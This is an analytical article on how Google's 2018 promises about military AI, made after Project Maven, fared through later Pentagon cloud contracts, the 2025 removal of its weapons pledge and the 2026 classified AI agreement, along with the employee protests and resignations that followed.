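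On balance, the email shows that the promise was narrow, not that Google broke it. Google's engineers stopped developing the software, and that work was what distinguished Google from any other seller of servers. The arrangement is much harder to reconcile with the opening of Greene's post, which said Google would "not support the use of AI for weaponized systems". Image-recognition software has to run on computers, and renting them out is support in the ordinary sense of the word. Whether Google broke that commitment depends on whether Maven's drones count as weaponized systems, and on whether the "workloads" included the image analysis, which Walker did not reveal. Employees who had heard Greene say "there will be no follow-on to Maven" had good reason to expect that Google would have nothing more to do with the project.

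### Greene's departure and the return to Pentagon cloud work

Greene wrote on 16 November 2018 that she would step down in January, according to Vanian (2018) in *Google Cloud CEO Diane Greene Is Stepping Down*. She said she had planned to stay two years when she joined in 2015 but had stayed three. She kept her seat on Alphabet's board. Dave (2018), in *Google Cloud names Thomas Kurian to replace CEO Diane Greene*, wrote that her exit followed "a tumultuous year for the business", but neither he nor Vanian reported that Maven was the cause. Kurian, her replacement, had spent 22 years at the software company Oracle.

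Under Kurian, Google began seeking the certifications it had lacked. In November 2019 Walker told a conference on AI and national security that the company was "pursuing actively additional certifications" for classified data. Defense One's *Google Wants More Work from the Defense Department* (2019) lists the work Google already had, including cybersecurity, business automation and the detection of deepfakes. Walker described the withdrawal from Maven as a decision about "a discrete contract, not a broader statement" on working with the Defense Department. He still ruled out weapons, saying "that's not an area that we're pursuing, given our background."

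These remarks were closer to a restatement of Greene's position than a change in it. She had also ruled out weapons, limited her promise about contracts to Maven and offered the military almost everything else. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, saw more of a shift, telling Defense One that the remarks seemed to represent "an evolution of thinking at Google". The emphasis had changed. Walker found it "frustrating" that people thought Google was against national security work, and he blamed rivals and their allies in Congress for encouraging the idea. In 2020 Google Cloud won a "seven figure" deal with the Defense Department, which ITPro's *Google Cloud secures deal with the US Department of Defense* described as a possible sign that Google had obtained the certifications.

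The Pentagon cancelled JEDI in July 2021 and announced a replacement, the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability (JWCC), to be divided among several companies. In November Kurian wrote that Google would "absolutely bid" if the Pentagon invited it. According to Nextgov's *Google wants a place on the next big DOD cloud contract* (2021), he explained that the principles no longer prevented a bid because the Pentagon would issue separate task orders for particular jobs, and Google need not bid on any that conflicted with its principles. Kurian acknowledged that "not every Googler will agree with this decision". TechRadar's *Google's military cloud deal is still ruffling feathers internally* reported that more than 1,000 employees wanted to know at a staff meeting that month how JWCC differed from JEDI, and that he replied that Google would be "proud to work with the DoD".

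The Pentagon awarded the contract on 7 December 2022, and DISA, the defence agency that manages it, lists Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle as the suppliers. Copp and O'Brien (2022) put its value at $9 billion for the four companies combined. Google had no guaranteed share, because the Pentagon would choose what to buy, and from whom, with each order. In an official news report, *Department Names Vendors to Provide Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability*, Lopez (2022) explains that the contract covers unclassified, secret and top-secret data and extends from the continental United States to ships and remote islands. John Sherman, the Pentagon's chief information officer, singled out its usefulness for Joint All-Domain Command and Control, a plan to collect information from every branch of the forces and help commanders act on it quickly.

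Unlike JEDI, JWCC lets Google decline a task order, which answers the objection Black raised in 2018. But this keeps Google to its principles only if Google can tell, when an order arrives, how the customer will use the service. A military unit can order storage or computing power without mentioning targets, and it may find new uses for the service later. JWCC was also no less military than JEDI. GeekWire had expected Google to drop out of JEDI partly because the system would serve troops in battle, and Lopez quotes an Air Force general who hoped that JWCC would support people "down in that foxhole". The contract can count as one of the "other forms of cloud initiatives" in Greene's post, provided that Google turns down orders that involve weapons.

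In Israel, Google accepted terms that appear to give up this freedom. Under Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract that Israel signed with Google and Amazon in 2021, the companies may not shut down their cloud services or deny them to particular government bodies, according to *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026). Google has said that the work is "not directed at" the secret or most sensitive computing that a military does for weapons and intelligence. Training materials that The Intercept obtained in 2022 showed that Google's full range of cloud AI tools, including face detection and object tracking, was available to Israeli ministries, among them the Ministry of Defense. Both statements can be true, because "directed at" describes Google's intended use, and a customer with the full set of tools can use them for something else.

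## 2025 and 2026: the weapons pledge removed and new Pentagon contracts

On 4 February 2025, Google deleted the weapons pledge, along with the other three items on its 2018 list of "AI applications we will not pursue". It replaced the old document with three broad tenets: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and "collaborative progress, together". Demis Hassabis, head of the AI lab Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, announced the change in Google's *Responsible AI*, a blog post that opens with the company's annual progress report. They wrote that they were "updating" the principles but did not mention weapons or list what they had removed. According to Engadget's *Google now thinks it's OK to use AI for weapons and surveillance*, The Washington Post spotted the difference.

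### The reasons, and what survived

Hassabis and Manyika argued that AI had grown from a niche research topic into something nearly "as pervasive as mobile phones and the internet itself". They added that the G7, the International Organization for Standardization and several democracies had published their own frameworks. Finally, they cited "a global competition taking place for AI leadership". They wanted democracies to lead, and companies and governments with democratic values to work together on AI that, among other things, "supports national security".

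The first two reasons explain why Google might revise a document from 2018, but not why it dropped a ban on weapons. Only the competition is relevant to the ban, and Hassabis and Manyika did not explain what national security now required that the pledge had prevented. Pichai and Greene had both promised plenty of military work under the pledge, and Google had won a place on the JWCC cloud contract while it was in force.

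Parts of the 2018 rules survived in a weaker form. Google had promised not to build technology whose purpose contravened international law and human rights. In *Our AI Principles*, it now promises only oversight and due diligence to keep its work in line with users' goals, social responsibility and "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights". ConductAtlas' *Google AI Principles* (2026) recorded the same wording on 24 September 2026. The main test for every project is now whether its benefits outweigh its risks, a test that in 2018 could not allow a project the weapons rule excluded. The distinction between bespoke work and general-purpose technology, one of Pichai's four factors, appears only in the blog post, where Hassabis and Manyika wrote that Google would "take into account" which kind a customer wanted. Google did not replace the exclusions on weapons and surveillance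 with anything specific.

*Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025) quoted Margaret Mitchell, who had co-led Google's ethical AI team, as saying that Google would "probably now work on deploying technology directly that can kill people". Asked for comment for the same article, a Google spokesperson sent the blog post. Amnesty International's *Google's shameful decision to reverse its ban on AI for weapons* (2025) warned of mass surveillance and of drones for "semi-automated signature strikes", which target people for their patterns of behaviour. The academics who supported Google's staff in 2018 had objected to the same kind of killing. *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), by the American privacy group EPIC, called the change a broken promise and traced that promise to Maven.

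Human Rights Watch (2025) was unsure how far Google had followed its old principles, but noted that workers "were at least able to cite them" when they objected to a project. It concluded that voluntary guidelines cannot replace law, since a company can abandon them at any time. EFF had worried in 2018 that nobody outside Google would check whether it followed its rules, and by 2025 Google had shown that it could also remove them without outside approval.

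### The drone-swarm contest

A year after the rewrite, Google still withdrew from a Pentagon weapons project, a contest offering $100 million in prizes for technology that would let a commander direct a swarm of autonomous drones by voice. Google's proposal was among the successful ones, but the company pulled out on 11 February 2026, a few weeks after submitting it. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) revealed the withdrawal on 28 April and reported that, according to internal records, the decision followed an ethics review.

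Google had told the government that it lacked "resourcing". In the longer text of the report, reprinted in UAS Vision's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest*, a company spokesperson said that Google preferred projects "where our models are most effective" and did not address questions about the review. The review is the most likely reason for the withdrawal, though the records do not prove it. Google has plenty of engineers who can turn a spoken command such as "left" into an instruction, and several employees on the project were disappointed to lose it. The later stages of the contest included "target-related awareness and sharing" and "launch to termination", which even a narrow reading of the 2018 weapons rule would have excluded.

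When Google dropped out of JEDI in 2018, it cited its principles first and its missing certifications second. In 2026 it left the ethics review out of its explanation. Google wanted more Pentagon business and had good reason to be discreet, especially by late April, when its spokesperson avoided the question about the review. By then the Pentagon had punished another supplier for setting ethical limits.

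### The agreement of 27 April 2026

Google was already supplying the Pentagon with AI for unclassified work. In July 2025 the Pentagon had picked Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to help develop AI for national security missions, as Albon (2025) reported in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*. In December the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a platform for its staff powered by Google's Gemini models. In *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*, Constantin (2026) put the platform's daily users at 1.5 million by June.

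The 2026 dispute was over classified networks and who would set the limits there. Alex Turner, a research scientist who left DeepMind over the eventual deal, cites a 9 January Pentagon memo that gave AI contractors 180 days to accept "any lawful use" of their products. His essay, *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026), is one participant's angry account. Anthropic refused to let the military use its Claude models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk, a designation it had previously reserved for foreign firms, and Anthropic sued. OpenAI and xAI accepted the Pentagon's terms.

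Turner quotes a *New York Times* report of 18 March in which two people familiar with the talks said that Google's retreat from Maven eight years earlier still made some in the Pentagon reluctant to rely on the company. A former official added that some in the administration feared Google "could bow out again" even if it signed. Greene's refusal to seek another Maven contract had evidently made a stronger impression on these officials than her promise to honour the first.

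On 27 April 2026, more than 600 employees sent Pichai a letter asking him to reject classified work. They included more than 20 directors, senior directors and vice presidents, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). The employees argued that refusal was "the only way to guarantee" that Google did not become associated with lethal autonomous weapons, mass surveillance and other harms, because such uses could otherwise occur "without our knowledge or the power to stop them".

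Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said the parties signed the agreement at 4 p.m. on Monday. If that was Washington time, Google signed less than four hours after Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) appeared, so the letter can hardly have influenced the terms. Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal* also gives Monday as the date and describes the agreement as an amendment to an existing contract. Several other outlets date it to Tuesday, when Google confirmed it.

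The Pentagon may use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose". A Pentagon official confirmed the substance of that wording to the Washington Examiner for *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026). Google has no "right to control or veto lawful government operational decision-making". The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal* quotes a clause under which the system "is not intended" and "should not be used" for autonomous weapons, including target selection, or domestic mass surveillance "without appropriate human oversight and control".

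That clause is weak. "Should not" expresses a wish, and experts told Nolan that it puts no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. The contract does not define "appropriate". It is also unclear whether the final words qualify only the weapons or the surveillance too. If they qualify both, even mass surveillance of Americans would be acceptable with a suitable person in charge. The clause does not cover surveillance abroad, although Google's 2018 exclusion was based on international norms and was not limited to Americans.

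The government can also ask Google to adjust its safety settings and content filters. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Nolan that Google would have to remove any safeguard in the model that blocked something lawful the government wanted to do. He thought OpenAI's contract gave at least some guarantee against certain kinds of domestic surveillance, but cautioned that unpublished parts of the contract might undermine it.

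A Google spokesperson defended the company's Pentagon work to Bloomberg, saying that Google was providing access to its commercial models through an API rather than building custom ones for the Pentagon, and called this "a responsible approach to supporting national security". The spokesperson told the Washington Examiner that the company supported government work in areas such as logistics, cybersecurity and translation, and that it still shared the "consensus" against domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight.

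The same distinction can explain why Google left the drone contest in February and signed in April. A voice control system for a drone swarm is a custom product with an obvious use, whereas Google sells Gemini to everyone. An anonymous DeepMind researcher told Nolan that models like Gemini were also too large and slow to run on a drone. But a general-purpose model can summarise intelligence or compare possible targets without customisation, and classified networks handle that kind of work. Google cannot see what users on those networks ask or what they do with the answers. Turner points out that Google therefore cannot apply the surviving test in its principles, which requires it to weigh a use's benefits against its risks.

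Greene wrote in 2018 that Google could "not control all downstream uses" of its technology, a remark about the limits of a supplier's knowledge. Under the 2026 agreement, Google also gave up any right to interfere with lawful uses it does learn about.

### Walker's memo and the resignations

Kent Walker, by then Google's president of global affairs, answered the staff in a memo on Tuesday 28 April. As quoted by Miller (2026) in *Google Defends Pentagon AI Deal After Employee Protest*, he wrote that the company had "proudly worked with defense departments" since its founding, but he did not directly confirm that the contract existed. "Proudly" is hard to reconcile with Google's plan to let Boston Dynamics' military contracts lapse and its retreat from Maven. The Verge Today's *Google defends allowing US military use of AI for classified operations* (2026) also quotes his argument in the memo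 that staying engaged with governments "will help democracies benefit from responsible technologies".

On 1 May, the Pentagon publicly named Google as one of eight companies with agreements for AI on classified networks (EconoTimes, *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny*, 2026).

The opposition continued through the summer. By early May the letter had about 1,000 signatures, and DeepMind's British staff had voted to unionise over military contracts. Fortune reported in June that the world's largest sovereign wealth fund was backing a push for more oversight of how governments used Google's AI and cloud services. That month a Google director resigned over the Pentagon contracts, accusing management of having "lost its moral compass" (Collins, 2026, *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’*). By August, several employees had publicly given the April deal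 as their reason for leaving, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026).

Jeff Dean, DeepMind's chief scientist, also left in August to found a startup. In 2018 he had signed a pledge never to support lethal autonomous weapons. Turner praised him for honouring it but acknowledged that no public information connects his departure with the Pentagon.

In October the research engineer Sofia Liguori resigned and, in a letter, urged her colleagues to "stay human". She objected to Google's contracts with Israel as well as to the Pentagon deal. In *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026), she said she could not stay at a company that was going to help kill people. Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026) relays a BBC report that several other DeepMind workers had recently resigned or were leaving.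 Google had not given up the Pentagon agreement in response.

### Why protest worked in 2018 and not in 2026

The 2018 protesters won less than people tend to remember, since Google finished the Maven contract before leaving the project. In 2026, staff asked Google to refuse a contract that it signed the same day, and a company that "honors its contracts" was unlikely to cancel one a week later. It will be fairer to compare the two protests when the agreement is due for renewal, but the staff were still in a much weaker position in 2026 than in 2018.

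About 1,000 people had signed the 2026 letter a week after the deal, compared with more than 4,000 who had signed the Maven letter when Greene gave way in 2018. About a third of the early signers in 2026 withheld their names for fear of retaliation. Nolan interviewed Laura Nolan, a former Google employee with the same surname who had resigned over Maven. She said Google had learned from that protest to restrict internal communication, and had closed its internal social network and many mailing lists like the one on which news of Maven first spread. According to the DeepMind researcher, some colleagues had not heard of the 2026 letter. Laura Nolan also blamed the smaller protest on layoffs and employers' hope that AI might replace engineers.

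Turner had concluded in January that petitions and even a hundred resignations would not work, because AI companies depend on a few people who are hard to replace. He therefore focused on Dean. He collected about 250 signatures asking Dean to act, had lunch with him on 17 March and wrote a 25-page proposal for contract terms and an internal review body. Dean signed a court brief supporting Anthropic. Hassabis told Turner to have two senior policy staff evaluate the proposal, but as far as Turner knows they never did. Turner writes that senior managers kept assuring him that Google would not sign an "all lawful use" deal.

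Turner infers from the contract's lack of binding limits that Dean never threatened to leave. This is plausible, but Turner was not present when Google's leaders discussed the deal, and Dean may have pressed Pichai and failed. Turner's account is more reliable about his own actions. It shows that an employee with a detailed alternative and access to some of the company's most senior people could not get that alternative considered in time.

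He also disputes Hassabis's assurance to staff that Google's principles "haven't changed". Hassabis had a point about one test, since Google did promise in 2018 to weigh benefits against risks. But the 2018 document also listed uses that Google would refuse, and Hassabis co-wrote the post announcing the version that dropped them. Without that list, employees could no longer argue that the April deal broke Google's rules, only that it was unwise. The rule-breaking argument might have failed even with the list in place, since Gemini's "principal purpose" is not to injure anyone.

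Google probably accepted the terms mainly because of what it risked by refusing. When it gave up Maven, it lost a small contract and the hope of more. In 2026 it had seen the Pentagon blacklist Anthropic, and Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, shows that the threat was real. Rivals had also accepted the terms, so the military would have had similar AI without Google. The drone contest supports this explanation, because Google left it when it could do so quietly and without a penalty.

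### Where Greene's post stands now

In August 2026, Greene's post was still on Google's blog, with no note that anything had changed since 2018. Google had added a notice dated 4 February 2025 to the top of Pichai's post, which was published the same day as Greene's, to say that it had updated its principles and to direct readers to the current version. The old list of exclusions remained below the notice.

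Greene's post is better read as a statement from 2018 than as current policy. Google has neither withdrawn nor reaffirmed it, so a customer who finds it today could mistake it for current policy. Greene introduced her sentence on weaponized systems as part of the principles announced that day, which no longer contain a weapons rule. Her promise about Maven, however, never depended on those principles.

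The Next Web reports that the data-analysis company Palantir took over Maven. The April agreement would let the Pentagon use Gemini alongside Maven if the use was lawful, and Google could still say that it had not sought a follow-on contract. None of the reporting on the agreement shows that the Pentagon has used Gemini with Maven.

| What Greene wrote in 2018 | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Google "will not support the use of AI for weaponized systems" | Not formally withdrawn, but no longer backed by the AI Principles. Google left the drone-swarm contest, then gave up any veto over lawful military uses of its AI. |
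| Google will "not pursue certain types of government contracts" | Google still turns some down, but its principles no longer list any types. |
| No "follow on contracts for the Maven project" | Kept on a literal reading. Reported roles since March 2019: the basic cloud computing in Walker's 2019 email, and Google's old algorithms, which the Maven team used until early 2020. |
| Google "honors its contracts" | Kept for Maven, which Google worked on until the contract ended in March 2019. |
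| Google will continue government work on cybersecurity, productivity tools, healthcare and cloud services | Kept and greatly expanded, through JWCC, GenAI.mil and the classified agreement. |
| Google "can not control all downstream uses" | Still true. On classified networks Google cannot see the uses either. |
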